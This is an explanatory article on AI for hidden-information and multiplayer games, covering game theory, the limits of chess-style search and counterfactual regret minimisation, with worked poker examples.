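# Game-playing AI beyond chess and Go: hidden information, simultaneous moves and cooperation

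## What do poker, Stratego and Hanabi demand that chess does not?

Alan Turing and David Champernowne wrote a chess engine, Turochamp, in 1948, and for decades afterwards researchers measured progress in game-playing AI mainly on chess, checkers and Go. Programs now beat the best human players at all three. These games suit a computer because two players take turns, both see the whole board, and what one wins the other loses. Poker, Stratego and Hanabi each break at least one of these conditions, as do most card games and nearly every negotiation, so the methods that worked for chess do not carry over to them unchanged. Researchers turned to game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose outcome depends on what other people decide.

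### What a chess program can take for granted

A very small game shows the kind of reasoning that chess allows. Two players take turns removing one or two counters from a pile, and whoever takes the last counter wins. With one or two counters left, the player to move wins at once. With three left, that player loses, because either move leaves the opponent one or two. With four or five, the player to move wins by leaving three. With six, the player to move loses again, and the same reasoning extends to a pile of any size. Game theorists call this reasoning from the end of a game to its beginning backward induction. The player to move with three counters left is in a losing position no matter how the game got there or what either player would have done with seven.

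Chess is the same in principle. The Hungarian mathematician László Kalmár showed in the late 1920s that every position in a game of this type is a win for one side, a win for the other or a draw. *Zermelo and the Early History of Game Theory* (Schwalbe and Walker, 1997) explains that Ernst Zermelo did not use backward induction in his 1913 work on chess, though textbooks often credit him with it. The first proof by that method seems to be in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern.

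Nobody can calculate chess to the end, since the tree of possible continuations already has 421 nodes after one move by each side. Instead, a program looks some way ahead, estimates the value of the positions where it stops, and passes those estimates back up the tree. This shortcut is valid because each new position in a game like chess starts a smaller game that a program can analyse independently of the rest, as Zhang and Sandholm (2026) point out in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*. The same approach works with dice. In backgammon both players see every roll, so a program can average over the rolls and still give each position a value of its own.

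### Taking the assumptions away

Poker players must act without seeing each other's cards. In Texas hold'em, the most widely played form, each player holds two private cards, and a player who has just looked at them faces 1,225 possible opposing hands. The player cannot tell these situations apart and so cannot act differently in each. Game theorists use the term information set for all the positions that a player cannot distinguish, given what that player has seen. A game in which some player cannot tell some positions apart has imperfect information, whereas chess and Go have perfect information. In Fog of War chess, a variant in which players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can reach, Zhang and Sandholm calculate that a single information set often holds a million positions and can hold a billion.

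Stratego also hides information, but from the first move and on a larger scale. Each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, then tries to find and capture the enemy flag, identifying opposing pieces mostly by attacking them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an estimate of 10^535 possible game states and describes the game as a contest of memory, deduction and bluffing. Ataraxos, the Stratego program in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025), uses one neural network to arrange the pieces and another to move them.

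In rock-paper-scissors, both players move at once, so neither can see the other's move and reply. Simultaneous moves are formally close to hidden information. The game is essentially the same if one player chooses first and writes the choice on a face-down card. The second player then has three possible positions (rock, paper or scissors on the card), all in one information set. *Dominated Actions in Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) explains that a player must therefore use the same probabilities at every position in an information set.

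In six-player poker, winnings and losses still add up to zero. But one player's losses may go to any of the other five, and a third player's mistake can make someone lose money despite playing correctly. The calculation used in chess relies on opposition between two sides, which six-player poker lacks.

Hanabi has no opponents. Its two to five players hold their cards facing outwards, so each sees everyone's hand except their own. They share a single score and try to play the cards in the right order. They may tell each other about their cards only through a limited supply of hints. Nobody has a reason to deceive, and the difficulty lies in working out what a partner's hint meant.

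Diplomacy, a board game about the great powers of Europe before the First World War, combines cooperation and competition. Its seven players need allies to make progress, but only one of them can win outright. They negotiate in private, where their promises are not binding, then write their orders in secret and reveal them at the same time.

| Game | Players | What a player cannot see | Moves | Payoffs |
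|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, Go | 2 | nothing | in turn | zero-sum |
| Two-player poker | 2 | the opponent's cards | in turn | zero-sum |
| Stratego | 2 | the identity of enemy pieces | in turn, after a secret set-up | zero-sum |
| Rock-paper-scissors | 2 | the choice the opponent is making | at once | zero-sum |
| Six-player poker | 6 | the opponents' cards | in turn | sum to zero, but without two fixed sides |
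| Hanabi | 2–5 | their own cards | in turn | shared |
| Diplomacy | 7 | others' orders and private talks | at once | mixed |

Two-player poker differs from chess in only one of the four conditions, hidden information. As in chess, the players take turns and the game is zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain is exactly the other's loss. That made poker a good test of hidden information in isolation, and a commentary in Communications of the ACM describes it as chess's successor in the role that the fruit fly plays in genetics.

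The phrase "cooperative game" has two conflicting meanings. Economists call a game cooperative if its rules let players make binding agreements. Forgó (2004), in *John von Neumann's Contribution to Modern Game Theory*, gives the example of two parties in a parliament that sign a deal on how to vote. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, drew the same distinction and assumed that each player acts alone. AI researchers usually mean a game whose players share one payoff, such as Hanabi. Diplomacy is non-cooperative in both senses, even though its players form alliances.

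### Strategies and equilibrium

Rock-paper-scissors is a small game that illustrates most of the theory. Let a win be worth 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. A strategy (or "policy" in AI research) is a rule that gives the probability of each action at each information set. One bad strategy is to always play rock. A mixed strategy randomises, for example by playing rock half the time and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

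An opponent who knows about this preference for rock can play paper, which wins half the time, ties a quarter and loses a quarter, for an average of 1/4 per round. Rock would average 0 and scissors −1/4, so paper is the best response, the strategy that earns the most against a fixed strategy of the other player. Against "always rock", paper would earn 1 per round.

A Nash equilibrium, named after the mathematician John Nash, is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. In rock-paper-scissors, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If one player always shows rock and the other always shows paper, the first gains by switching to scissors, then the second gains by switching to rock, and so on. The only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random, playing each action a third of the time. Every reply to that strategy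 wins, ties and loses equally often, so neither player can do better by changing.

Exploitability measures how far a strategy falls short of this. For a single strategy, *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it as what a fully rational opponent can earn above the value of the game, which is the average result when both sides play an equilibrium. The value of rock-paper-scissors is 0, so exploitability is 1/4 for the rock-heavy mixture, 1 for "always rock" and 0 for the even mixture. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) instead scores a pair of strategies, one for each seat, by the average winnings of a best-responding opponent who plays half the games in each seat. A pair made up of the rock-heavy mixture and the even mixture scores 1/8. Zero means the same thing under both conventions, but other scores can differ, so comparisons between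 programs need to account for which convention was used.

### The minimax theorem

Von Neumann presented the minimax theorem at a seminar in Göttingen in 1926 and published it in 1928. *John von Neumann's Conception of the Minimax Theorem* (Kjeldsen, 2001) reconstructs his argument, which begins by treating a strategy as a complete plan, drawn up before play, for every situation that could arise. If each player chooses such a plan, even a long game reduces to one simultaneous choice, and poker becomes like rock-paper-scissors with a vast number of options.

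Now let each player prepare for the worst. If players may not randomise, the first player in rock-paper-scissors can guarantee no better than −1, since any fixed choice has a reply that beats it. The second player, for the same reason, cannot be sure of holding the first below +1. Between the two guarantees lies a gap, and nothing determines what will happen inside it. Von Neumann proved that mixed strategies close the gap in every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many plans. Write u(x, y) for the first player's average payoff when the players use mixed strategies x and y. Then

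max min u(x, y) = min max u(x, y) = v,

where the first player chooses x to maximise and the second chooses y to minimise. The number v is the value of the game. The French mathematician Émile Borel had seen the importance of mixed strategies before this, but he failed to prove the equality and even doubted that it held.

Forgó gives a less symmetric example, a penalty kick in football with invented but plausible scoring rates. If neither side randomises, the kicker can guarantee 5 goals in ten attempts and the goalkeeper can guarantee conceding no more than 8. If both use the optimal mixture, about 42% right, 42% left and 17% down the middle, both guarantees become roughly 7.2.

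The theorem means that a program playing an equilibrium strategy earns at least the value of the game on average against any opponent, even one that knows the strategy in full. The value may favour one seat, but if the players swap seats regularly, this advantage cancels out and the program does not lose on average. It can still lose individual games, and in poker it will lose many.

Critics have complained that the guarantee is only defensive. The even mixture earns nothing on average from an opponent who always shows rock, although paper would win every round. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* notes that in complex games, even strategies with low but nonzero exploitability tend to win reliably against real opponents. This is an observation from practice that von Neumann's theorem does not imply.

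Outside two-player zero-sum games, the guarantee disappears. Nash proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium, whatever the number of players or the payoffs, but knowing one may be of little use. Two people walking towards each other in a corridor pass safely if both keep left or both keep right. Each arrangement is an equilibrium, but they collide if one person follows the first and the other follows the second. Finding an equilibrium is also harder. A program can compute one for a two-player zero-sum game in time that grows moderately with the size of the game. *Projected Exploitability Descent for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) contrasts this with multiplayer and non-zero-sum games, where the problem is PPAD-hard, meaning that researchers know no fast general method for solving it.

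### Poker before the computers

Game theorists studied poker long before any machine could play it well, largely because bluffing looked like pure psychology. Von Neumann and Morgenstern devoted a section of their 1944 book to simplified versions of the game. Ferguson and Ferguson describe one of these in *On the Borel and von Neumann Poker Models*. Two players each put one unit in the pot and receive a random number between 0 and 1 as a hand. The first player either checks, in which case the higher number wins the pot, or bets a fixed amount, in which case the second player calls or folds.

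When the bet equals the pot of two units, the solution is for the first player to bet with any hand above 7/9 or below 1/9, and for the second player to call with any hand above 5/9. Exactly one bet in three is therefore a bluff. At that rate, a second player holding 5/9 does equally well by calling or folding, because a call risks two units to win four and beats only the bluffs, so it earns 4 × 1/3 − 2 × 2/3 = 0 on average. If the first player bluffed less, the second player could safely fold middling hands and the first player's strong hands would earn less, while more bluffing would make calling profitable.

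The bluffs come from the worst hands, as professional gamblers already knew. Any weak hand loses if a bluff is called, so the player bluffs with the worst ones and checks with middling ones, which can still win when the hands are compared. Borel's 1938 model differs only in that a player who does not bet forfeits the pot. In that model, bluffing with the best of the weak hands is better, because they can no longer win by checking and an opponent may mistakenly call with a worse hand.

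In 1950 the American mathematician Harold Kuhn, in *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, simplified the game further, to a deck of three cards and a single bet of one unit. Even so, the first player has 27 complete plans and the second 64. Kuhn solved it by hand, found bluffing in the solution, and showed that the player who acts first loses an average of 1/18 of a unit per hand. Real poker, with 2,598,960 possible five-card hands, was out of reach, but Kuhn thought the obstacle was its size, writing that "this complexity is computational". He made an exception for one of his simplifications, limiting the game to two players.

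## Why does chess-style search fail when something is hidden?

Chess-style search breaks down on hidden-information games even when they are small enough to solve by hand, so size, which Kuhn blamed for keeping real poker out of reach, is not the only obstacle. The search needs each position to have a value that depends only on what can still happen from there. When something is hidden, a position's value also depends on options elsewhere in the game, including ones the players have already turned down.

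### Coin Toss

Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, show this with a game called Coin Toss. A fair coin lands heads or tails, and only player 1 sees it. Player 1 may sell the coin, gaining 0.5 if it landed heads and losing 0.5 if it landed tails. Otherwise player 1 plays on, and player 2 guesses the side. Player 1 loses 1 if the guess is right and gains 1 if it is wrong. The game is zero-sum, so player 2 tries to minimize player 1's average payoff.

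Let q be the probability that player 2 guesses heads. If the coin shows heads, playing on earns player 1 an average of (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. If it shows tails, playing on earns 2q − 1. Player 1 knows the side and takes whichever option pays more, so the average over both sides is

½ max(0.5, 1 − 2q) + ½ max(−0.5, 2q − 1).

At q = 1/4 this average is 0. Player 1 then earns 0.5 with heads and −0.5 with tails by playing on, the same as by selling. Player 2 cannot push the average lower, because player 1 can always sell and average 0. So player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time.

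If we swap the prices, so that tails sells for 0.5 and getting rid of heads costs 0.5, the same calculation gives q = 3/4.

| Chance that player 2 guesses heads | Player 1's average when heads is the valuable side | Player 1's average when tails is the valuable side |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 1/4 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3/4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

After "play on", Player 2 faces the same coin, the same two guesses and the same payoffs in both versions, yet the best strategy for one version gives away half a unit per round in the other. A search that starts at the guess and looks only forward cannot distinguish the two versions.

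### Solving the hidden cards as if they were open

Bridge programmers found a way around the problem of hidden cards long before anyone had a good solution. In bridge, two partnerships compete to win tricks, and one player, the declarer, tries to take a promised number of them. *GIB* (Ginsberg, 2001) describes a program of the same name, which Ginsberg introduced in 1998, and credits the basic idea to a 1989 proposal by Levy. The program deals the unseen cards at random many times, keeping only deals that fit the bidding and the play so far. In each deal, it tries every card it could play and solves the rest of the hand as if all four players could see everything. It then plays the card with the best total across all the deals. Researchers call this technique Perfect Information Monte Carlo.

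GIB worked well. In 1994 the champion Bob Hamman had said that bridge programs "would have to improve to be hopeless". On 180 problems from a commercial training program, GIB solved 100, while an older program, Bridge Baron, solved 33. In a card-play contest during the 1998 world championships, GIB faced 34 of the best players in the world, led at the halfway mark and finished twelfth.

But Frank and Basin's *Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (1996; journal version 1998) showed that the technique cannot play optimally, however many deals it samples, because of two separate faults, strategy fusion and non-locality.

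Strategy fusion arises because the search solves each deal separately and so may pick a different action in each. A real player cannot tell the deals apart and must act the same way in all of them. Ginsberg gives an example in which the declarer does not know which opponent, West or East, holds the queen of spades. One line of play wins if West has it and another wins if East has it. A third line postpones the guess, and a fourth wins in either case. The third line still requires a guess, but the search has access to all the cards in each sampled deal and so always guesses correctly. It therefore scores the third line as a certain win, equal to the fourth, and picks between them at random.

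The same fault can make the search overestimate what an opponent knows. *Perfect Information Monte Carlo with Postponing Reasoning* (Arjonilla, Saffidine and Cazenave, 2024) gives an example based on rock-paper-scissors, in which the first player can leave before the game for a payoff of −0.6. Playing is worth 0, so the first player should stay. But a search that solves each case as an open game assumes the second player can see the first player's move and beat it, so it values playing at −1 and leaves.

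A player who expects to see everything on the next move also has no reason to give anything up to get information now. *Lifting Model Sampling for General Game Playing* reports that a competition for programs that must play unfamiliar games included three games designed to test whether programs valued information, and that the results confirmed this weakness.

Search fails on Coin Toss because of non-locality, meaning that the right move in one part of a game depends on what the players could do in another part. Suppose that player 1 can now sell heads for 2 but can only get rid of tails by paying 2. Player 1 always sells heads, since playing on can never bring more than 1, and always plays on with tails. Player 2 therefore gets to guess only when the coin shows tails, and should always guess tails. A search that samples heads and tails equally often guesses at random, which earns player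 2 half a unit less per round on average. *Understanding the Success of Perfect Information Monte Carlo Sampling in Game Tree Search* (Long, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2010) includes a game tree with the same structure.

Better guesses about the hidden cards do not fully solve this problem. *The αμ Search Algorithm for the Game of Bridge* (Cazenave and Ventos, 2019) gives an example with three equally likely deals, in which an opponent who knows the real deal chooses between going left and going right. If the opponent goes right, our player wins only in deal 1. If the opponent goes left, our player has two moves, one that wins only in deal 1 and one that wins in deals 2 and 3. The second move looks twice as good, but an opponent who expects it will go left in deal 1 and right in deals 2 and 3, so our player never wins. The first move is better because it wins in deal 1 whichever way the opponent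 goes.

Researchers have fixed strategy fusion more easily than non-locality. *MAPLE* (2026) describes growing a single search tree whose nodes are information sets, so that samples of the same situation share statistics and lead to one decision. Arjonilla and colleagues instead treat the cards as open only after several moves. They prove that a long enough delay removes strategy fusion entirely in any finite game, though in the worst case this means searching to the end of the game. *Finding Optimal Strategies for Imperfect Information Games* (Frank, Basin and Matsubara, 1998) presents a bridge method that solved over 95% of a set of problems, compared with 66% for sampling, and revealed five errors in the expert text the problems came from.

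### Why it still plays some card games well

Despite these faults, Arjonilla and colleagues still described techniques of this kind in 2024 as the state of the art in various trick-taking games. To find out why they work well, Long and colleagues generated 10,000 artificial games for each combination of settings and had a sampling player compete against an equilibrium strategy. Sampling did worst when the last choices often still decided who won. In such games the search always calculates that it can recover from a mistake later, so it treats early moves as unimportant.

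They then measured real games and found that in skat, a German card game for three, and in hearts, the last choice made no difference to the result in 80% to nearly 100% of cases. Each card played also shrinks the set of possible deals, so the game soon comes close to one where all cards are visible. They estimated from the artificial games with similar properties that sampling loses only about 0.1 points per game in skat, on a scale where a win is 1 and a loss −1. The loss was also small in skat endgames that were still undecided with three tricks left. Over a 180-deal tournament, mistakes in those endgames would lose a player about 11 tournament points, while luck alone moves a player's score by hundreds.

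Poker has neither property, since bets reveal no cards. Against an equilibrium opponent in Kuhn's three-card game, the sampling player did as well as an equilibrium player. But against an opponent who knew how it played, it lost 0.166 per hand in the second seat, where equilibrium play would have earned 0.056. Long and colleagues did not test how much an opponent could exploit sampling in skat or hearts, so their explanation covers typical opponents better than those trying to exploit it.

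### Why a strategy must randomise, and why players bluff

A chess player's best move is still the best if it is announced in advance. In the original Coin Toss, a player 2 who always guesses heads loses an average of 0.75 per round once player 1 notices the habit, and one who always guesses tails loses 0.25. Player 2 can hold the average loss to 0 only by mixing the two guesses.

Bluffing has the same origin, and it can be derived from a game simpler than von Neumann's. Two players each put one unit in the pot, and player 1 draws a card that is equally likely to be a winner or a loser. Only player 1 sees it. Player 1 can fold and lose the unit, or raise by one more. Player 2 can then fold, or call by adding a unit too, in which case the card decides who takes the pot. Player 1 always raises with a winner, and the only unknown is b, how often player 1 should raise with a loser.

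If player 2 calls every raise, player 1 averages (1 − b)/2 per hand. If player 2 folds to every raise, player 1 averages b. Player 1 therefore earns nothing by never bluffing (b = 0) against an opponent who always folds, or by always bluffing (b = 1) against one who always calls. The two formulas are equal at b = 1/3, where player 1 earns 1/3 per hand whatever player 2 does, without needing to judge the opponent's expressions or character.

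How often player 1 should bluff with the losing card depends on how often player 1 raises with the winning one. Zhang and Sandholm describe this difficulty more generally, noting that a player's best action in one state can depend on what the same player does in a completely different state. A program that solves sampled deals as if all cards were visible would never bluff here. Player 2 would see the losing card and always call, so raising would lose two units and folding only one. Ginsberg noted a related gap in GIB's bidding. Human experts sometimes avoid a bid that would tell the opponents too much, but his algorithm ignored what its bids revealed.

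### What a correct search has to keep track of

A search needs the probability of each hidden state, which depends on how the players have been acting. Brown and Sandholm suppose that in the original Coin Toss player 1 plays on three quarters of the time with heads and half of the time with tails. If player 1 plays on, the chance of heads is then 0.75/(0.75 + 0.5), or 60%. GIB roughly approximated this by giving less weight to deals in which an opponent would probably have played a different card. In longer games the searching player's own strategy also matters, because it determines what the opponent can infer.

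These probabilities are not enough. A program that takes the 60% as fixed will guess heads every time, and player 1 can respond by selling whenever the coin is heads and playing on only when it is tails, for an average of 0.75 per round. Even the correct probabilities do not determine how player 2 should guess. In equilibrium, player 1 must play on equally often with heads and with tails, or player 2 could profit by always guessing the more common side. The chance of heads when player 2 guesses is therefore 50%, whichever side is the valuable one. Every guess then does equally well against player 1, yet the correct strategy is to guess heads 1/4 of the time in one version and 3/4 of the time in the other.

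The missing information is what player 1 could have earned by selling. Player 2 must ensure that player 1 never earns more than that by playing on, whichever side is up. With the original prices, this requires 1 − 2q ≤ 0.5 for heads and 2q − 1 ≤ −0.5 for tails, and only q = 1/4 satisfies both. With the prices swapped, the limits are −0.5 and 0.5, and only q = 3/4 works. Safe subgame solving, which later poker programs used, builds such limits into the search. Another approach redefines a position as a public belief state, which includes the probabilities of the hidden states.

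In Coin Toss the limits are the two prices. In a real game, play would continue after a sale, so the value of selling would depend on how player 2 acted from then on. Brown and Sandholm point out that a program that recomputes its strategy during play would also do so after a sale, which changes the value of selling and therefore the limits.

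## How is a near-optimal strategy computed for a game with hidden cards?

A program can avoid the problem that recomputing causes in Coin Toss by computing one strategy for the whole game before play starts. It stores the probability of each action at each information set and looks these up as it plays. The strategy should be a Nash equilibrium, or close to one. The three-card poker game that Kuhn solved by hand in 1950 is small enough to show how a computer finds such a strategy.

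### Kuhn poker

The deck holds a jack, a queen and a king, and the king is highest. Each player puts one unit in the pot and takes a card, and nobody sees the third. Player 1 can check or bet one unit. If player 1 bets, player 2 can fold, losing one unit, or call, and then the higher card wins two. If player 1 checks, player 2 can also check, and the higher card wins one unit. Player 2 can instead bet one unit, and player 1 must then fold or call. Each player faces two kinds of decision with each of three cards, so there are 12 information sets.

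Neither player should ever fold a king to a bet or call with a jack. In equilibrium, player 2 also bluffs with the jack a third of the time after a check and calls a bet with the queen a third of the time. Player 1 has infinitely many equilibrium strategies. Player 1 can bluff with the jack with any probability α between 0 and 1/3, but must bet the king with probability 3α and always check the queen at first. If player 2 bets after that check, player 1 calls with the queen with probability α + 1/3.

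The factor of three prevents player 2 from exploiting player 1's bets. If three bets in four come from the king, a player 2 who calls with the queen wins 2 once for every three times they lose 2. The average loss is 1, the same as for folding. In the simplest equilibrium α is 0, so player 1 always checks first. The jack then loses 1 on average, the queen loses 1/3 and the king wins 7/6, which average to Kuhn's −1/18. Every other equilibrium gives player 1 the same average result.

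### The sequence form

A linear programme is the problem of maximising a sum such as 3x + 2y when the variables must satisfy equations and inequalities of the same simple kind. Computers solve such problems efficiently, and an equilibrium of any two-player zero-sum game is the solution to one. The oldest formulation finds the best mixture of von Neumann's complete plans. This is manageable for Kuhn poker, but the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of information sets. *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved* (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Leduc hold'em, a research game with six cards and two betting rounds, which has only 288 information sets but more than 10^86 plans.

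Using the probability of each action at each information set as the variables would require far fewer variables. However, the payoff would no longer be linear, because the chance of reaching a given end of the game depends on the product of the probabilities of the player's own choices, as an MIT lecture explains. If player 1 checks the queen with probability p and then calls with probability c, the payoff contains the term p × c, which a linear programme cannot handle.

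The sequence form solves the problem by making the product itself a variable. For the queen, player 1 has four variables: x(bet), x(check), x(check, call) and x(check, fold). They must satisfy

x(bet) + x(check) = 1,
x(check, call) + x(check, fold) = x(check).

Every term of the payoff is now a constant multiplied by one variable from each player, so the payoff is linear when the opponent's strategy is fixed. To find player 1's strategy, the linear programme adds a variable for each of player 2's information sets, representing the payoff that player 1 can still count on there if player 2 replies as well as possible. In the solution, x(check, call) divided by x(check) is the probability of calling. Kuhn poker needs 12 sequence variables per player, and in general the number grows in proportion to the size of the game.

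The Soviet mathematician I. V. Romanovskii described the idea in 1962, and Daphne Koller, Nimrod Megiddo and Bernhard von Stengel arrived at it independently in the 1990s. In 2003 researchers in Alberta used it on simplified versions of limit hold'em to build the first competitive poker program. Two years later Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm solved Rhode Island hold'em, a research game. They first merged equivalent information sets, which left 3.94 million.

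Real poker was still too large to solve. Bowling and colleagues explain that the efficient methods for linear programmes need memory that grows with the square of the number of information sets. Two-player limit hold'em has 1.38 × 10^13 information sets even after equivalent ones are merged, which squared is about 2 × 10^26. In 1997 Koller and Avi Pfeffer thought it unlikely that anyone would ever solve full-scale poker. Programmers instead treated similar hands as identical, which typically shrank the game from about 10^18 positions to about 10^7, and solved the smaller game.

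### Regret matching

Another approach is to let two copies of a program play each other many times and learn from their mistakes. After each round, a player compares what each action would have earned with what the strategy earned, and adds the difference, called regret, to a running total for that action. Regret matching, which Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell introduced in 2000, sets the next strategy from these totals. The player skips actions with a negative total and plays the others in proportion to their totals. If the totals are 6 for paper, 2 for rock and −3 for scissors, the player shows paper three quarters of the time and rock one quarter. If no total is positive, all actions get the same probability.

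If a player has |A| actions whose payoffs never differ by more than L, the largest total regret after T rounds is at most L√(|A|T), whatever the opponent does. The average regret per round therefore shrinks towards zero.

If both players have low regret, their average strategies are close to an equilibrium. Suppose that after T rounds neither player's average regret exceeds ε. Then no fixed strategy would have earned player 1 more than ε above player 1's actual average. A fixed strategy earns the same on average against each of player 2's past strategies in turn as it does against the average of those strategies. So no strategy earns player 1 more than ε above that actual average against player 2's average strategy, and the same holds with the players reversed. Because one player's winnings are the other's losses, the reversed bound also means that player 1's average strategy earns at least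 player 1's actual average minus ε against player 2's average strategy. The two average strategies are therefore a 2ε-equilibrium, meaning that neither player can gain more than 2ε by changing strategy.

This argument covers only the average strategies, and only in two-player zero-sum games. With more players, the averages need not form an equilibrium. The strategies of individual rounds may never settle. In rock-paper-scissors, they can keep cycling from rock to paper to scissors, even though the averages approach one third for each action.

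### Counterfactual regret minimisation

Regret matching over complete plans would need more than 10^86 running totals for Leduc hold'em. In 2007, *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, by Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues, showed that a program can instead keep separate totals at each information set. This method is called counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR).

The counterfactual value of an action is its average payoff multiplied by the probability that the cards and the opponent's actions would bring the game to that information set if the player were trying to get there. In symbols,

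v(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(h) · u(h, a),

where the sum runs over the positions h in information set I. The factor π₋ᵢ(h) is the probability that chance and the opponent contribute to reaching h, and u(h, a) is the average payoff if the player takes action a there and both players then follow their current strategies. The player's own probability of getting there is left out on purpose. If it were included, a player who currently never took some path would have no regrets on it and could never learn that it was good.

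The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Give every action at every information set the same probability.
2. Go through the game tree and calculate the counterfactual value of every action under the current strategies.
3. At each information set, subtract the average value of the current strategy from the value of each action, and add the difference to the running total for that action.
4. Use regret matching on the totals to set the next strategy.
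5. Add the current strategy to a running average, giving it more weight the more likely the player was to reach that information set by their own choices. Return to step 2.

Zinkevich and colleagues proved that a player's regret over the whole game is never more than the sum of the positive regrets at that player's information sets. Reducing each of these separately is therefore enough, as long as players never forget what they have seen and done. After T rounds, the average regret of player i is at most

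Δ |Iᵢ| √|A| / √T,

where Δ is the difference between the largest and smallest payoffs, |Iᵢ| is the number of the player's information sets and |A| is the largest number of actions at any of them.

The program stores two numbers for each action, a regret total and an average, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of information sets instead of its square. Halving the bound on the error takes four times as many rounds. In Kuhn poker Δ is 4 and each player has six information sets with two actions each, so the bound is about 34/√T. Guaranteeing an average regret of 0.01 would take about 11.5 million rounds. In practice CFR usually converges much faster than its bound.

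### One update by hand

Suppose player 1 holds the jack in Kuhn poker and both players start by choosing each action with equal probability. If player 1 bets, player 2 folds half the time, and player 1 wins 1. The other half of the time player 2 calls, and player 1 loses 2. Betting therefore averages −0.5. If player 1 checks, player 2 checks half the time, and player 1 loses 1. The other half of the time player 2 bets, and player 1 either folds and loses 1 or calls and loses 2, for an average of −1.5. Checking therefore averages −1.25.

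The uniform strategy earns the average of the two, −0.875. Betting earns 0.375 more than that and checking earns 0.375 less. Player 1 gets the jack a third of the time, so the counterfactual regrets are +0.125 for betting and −0.125 for checking. Only betting has a positive total, so in round 2 player 1 always bets the jack. The same calculation gives the same regrets for the queen and the king, so player 1 bets with every card.

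Always betting the jack is a poor strategy, but it was the right response to an opponent who folds at random. Player 2 has also been learning, and in round 2 always calls with a queen or a king and always bets after a check. Betting the jack now loses 2, while checking and then folding loses 1. The regret for checking is therefore 1, or 1/3 after weighting, and the regret for betting is 0. The total regrets become 0.125 for betting and −0.125 + 0.333 = 0.208 for checking. In round 3, player 1 bets the jack with probability 0.125/0.333, or 37.5%.

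The correction continues in later rounds. Player 2 gains by calling with the queen whenever player 1 bets the jack more than a third as often as the king. Once player 2 calls with the queen often enough, betting the jack loses more than checking it, and the regret for checking grows. Player 1 can bet the king with probability at most 1, so the average probability of bluffing with the jack cannot stay above 1/3. It can end up anywhere from 0 to 1/3, because every value in that range belongs to an equilibrium.

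Player 1 never checks in round 2, so step 5 of the algorithm gives no weight in the average to what player 1 would have done after checking in that round.

### What the faster versions change

**Sampling** reduces the work per round. Zinkevich and colleagues dealt one random set of cards per round and updated only the information sets that could occur with it. Their simplified version of limit hold'em had 1.65 × 10^12 positions, but each round visited only 18,496 of them, and a single processor core got through about 750 rounds a second. Sampling makes each round less accurate, so more rounds are needed, but the work per round falls by a much larger factor. After 200 million rounds, the program had visited each position fewer than 2.5 times on average, and its strategy lost less than 13 mbb/hand to the best opponent within the simplified game. Two billion rounds, which took less than 14 days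 on four processors, reduced this loss to 2.2 mbb/hand. Researchers have since developed many other sampling methods, known as Monte Carlo CFR. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* points out that for the largest games, even a moderate number of passes through the whole tree takes too much computation.

**CFR+**, which the programmer Oskari Tammelin devised in 2014, goes back to full passes. *Solving Heads-up Limit Texas Hold'em* (Tammelin, Burch and colleagues, 2015) describes three more changes. Most importantly, CFR+ resets any negative total to zero. If an action has a total of −100 and starts to gain 1 per round, ordinary regret matching waits 100 rounds before trying it again, while CFR+ tries it in the next round. CFR+ also weights round t by t in the average, so poor early strategies count for less. Finally, the players update in turn, so player 2 responds to the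 strategy player 1 has just computed. The proven worst-case rate is still 1/√T, as for CFR, but CFR+ is much faster in practice. Weighting later rounds more heavily helps CFR+ but makes ordinary CFR worse.

Updating the players in turn often speeds up the calculation by one or two orders of magnitude, according to Li and Huang (2026), in *Why Alternation Speeds Up Counterfactual Regret Minimization?*. The usual explanation is that player 2 benefits from a perfect prediction of player 1's next strategy. Li and Huang tested this on a family of games with two actions per player. They gave a simultaneous method the same fresh information as the alternating method, but only as a temporary prediction that it discarded after use. The alternating method added the information to its permanent totals. The predictive method ended up 5 to 154 times further from equilibrium than the alternating one, with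 a median of 28.7. Three other explanations also failed on 47 matrix games (games with one simultaneous choice) and three small sequential games, so nobody yet knows exactly why alternation is so much faster.

**Discounting** multiplies old totals by a factor below 1 in each round, so that early mistakes matter less over time. Brown and Sandholm's 2019 version uses separate factors for positive and negative totals. CFR+ sets negative totals to zero, which is equivalent to giving them a factor of 0.

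A further change, **prediction**, is to choose each strategy as though the next round's regrets will match the last round's. Gabriele Farina, Christian Kroer and Sandholm added this to CFR+ in 2021. The jack in Kuhn poker shows the effect of resetting and predicting. If both players still update at the same time, the three methods below play the first two rounds identically and differ in round 3.

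| Method | Total for betting | Total for checking | Chance of betting the jack in round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFR | 0.125 | 0.208 | 37.5% |
| CFR with negative totals reset to zero | 0.125 | 0.333 | 27% |
| The same, with prediction | 0.125 | 0.667 | 16% |

Each change makes the player abandon a bad bluff more quickly. All of these methods keep a table with an entry for every information set, which is impossible in the largest games. Neural networks can replace the table, but most programs that use them approximate the original CFR. *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a neural method that includes resetting, discounting and prediction. It converged faster than comparable neural methods on standard test games.

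### Using the current strategy instead of the average

Storing the average strategy takes as much memory as storing the regrets, so a method whose current strategy converged would need only half the memory. But the current strategy can fail to converge under both regret matching with resetting and its predictive form, even in a game with only three actions per player.

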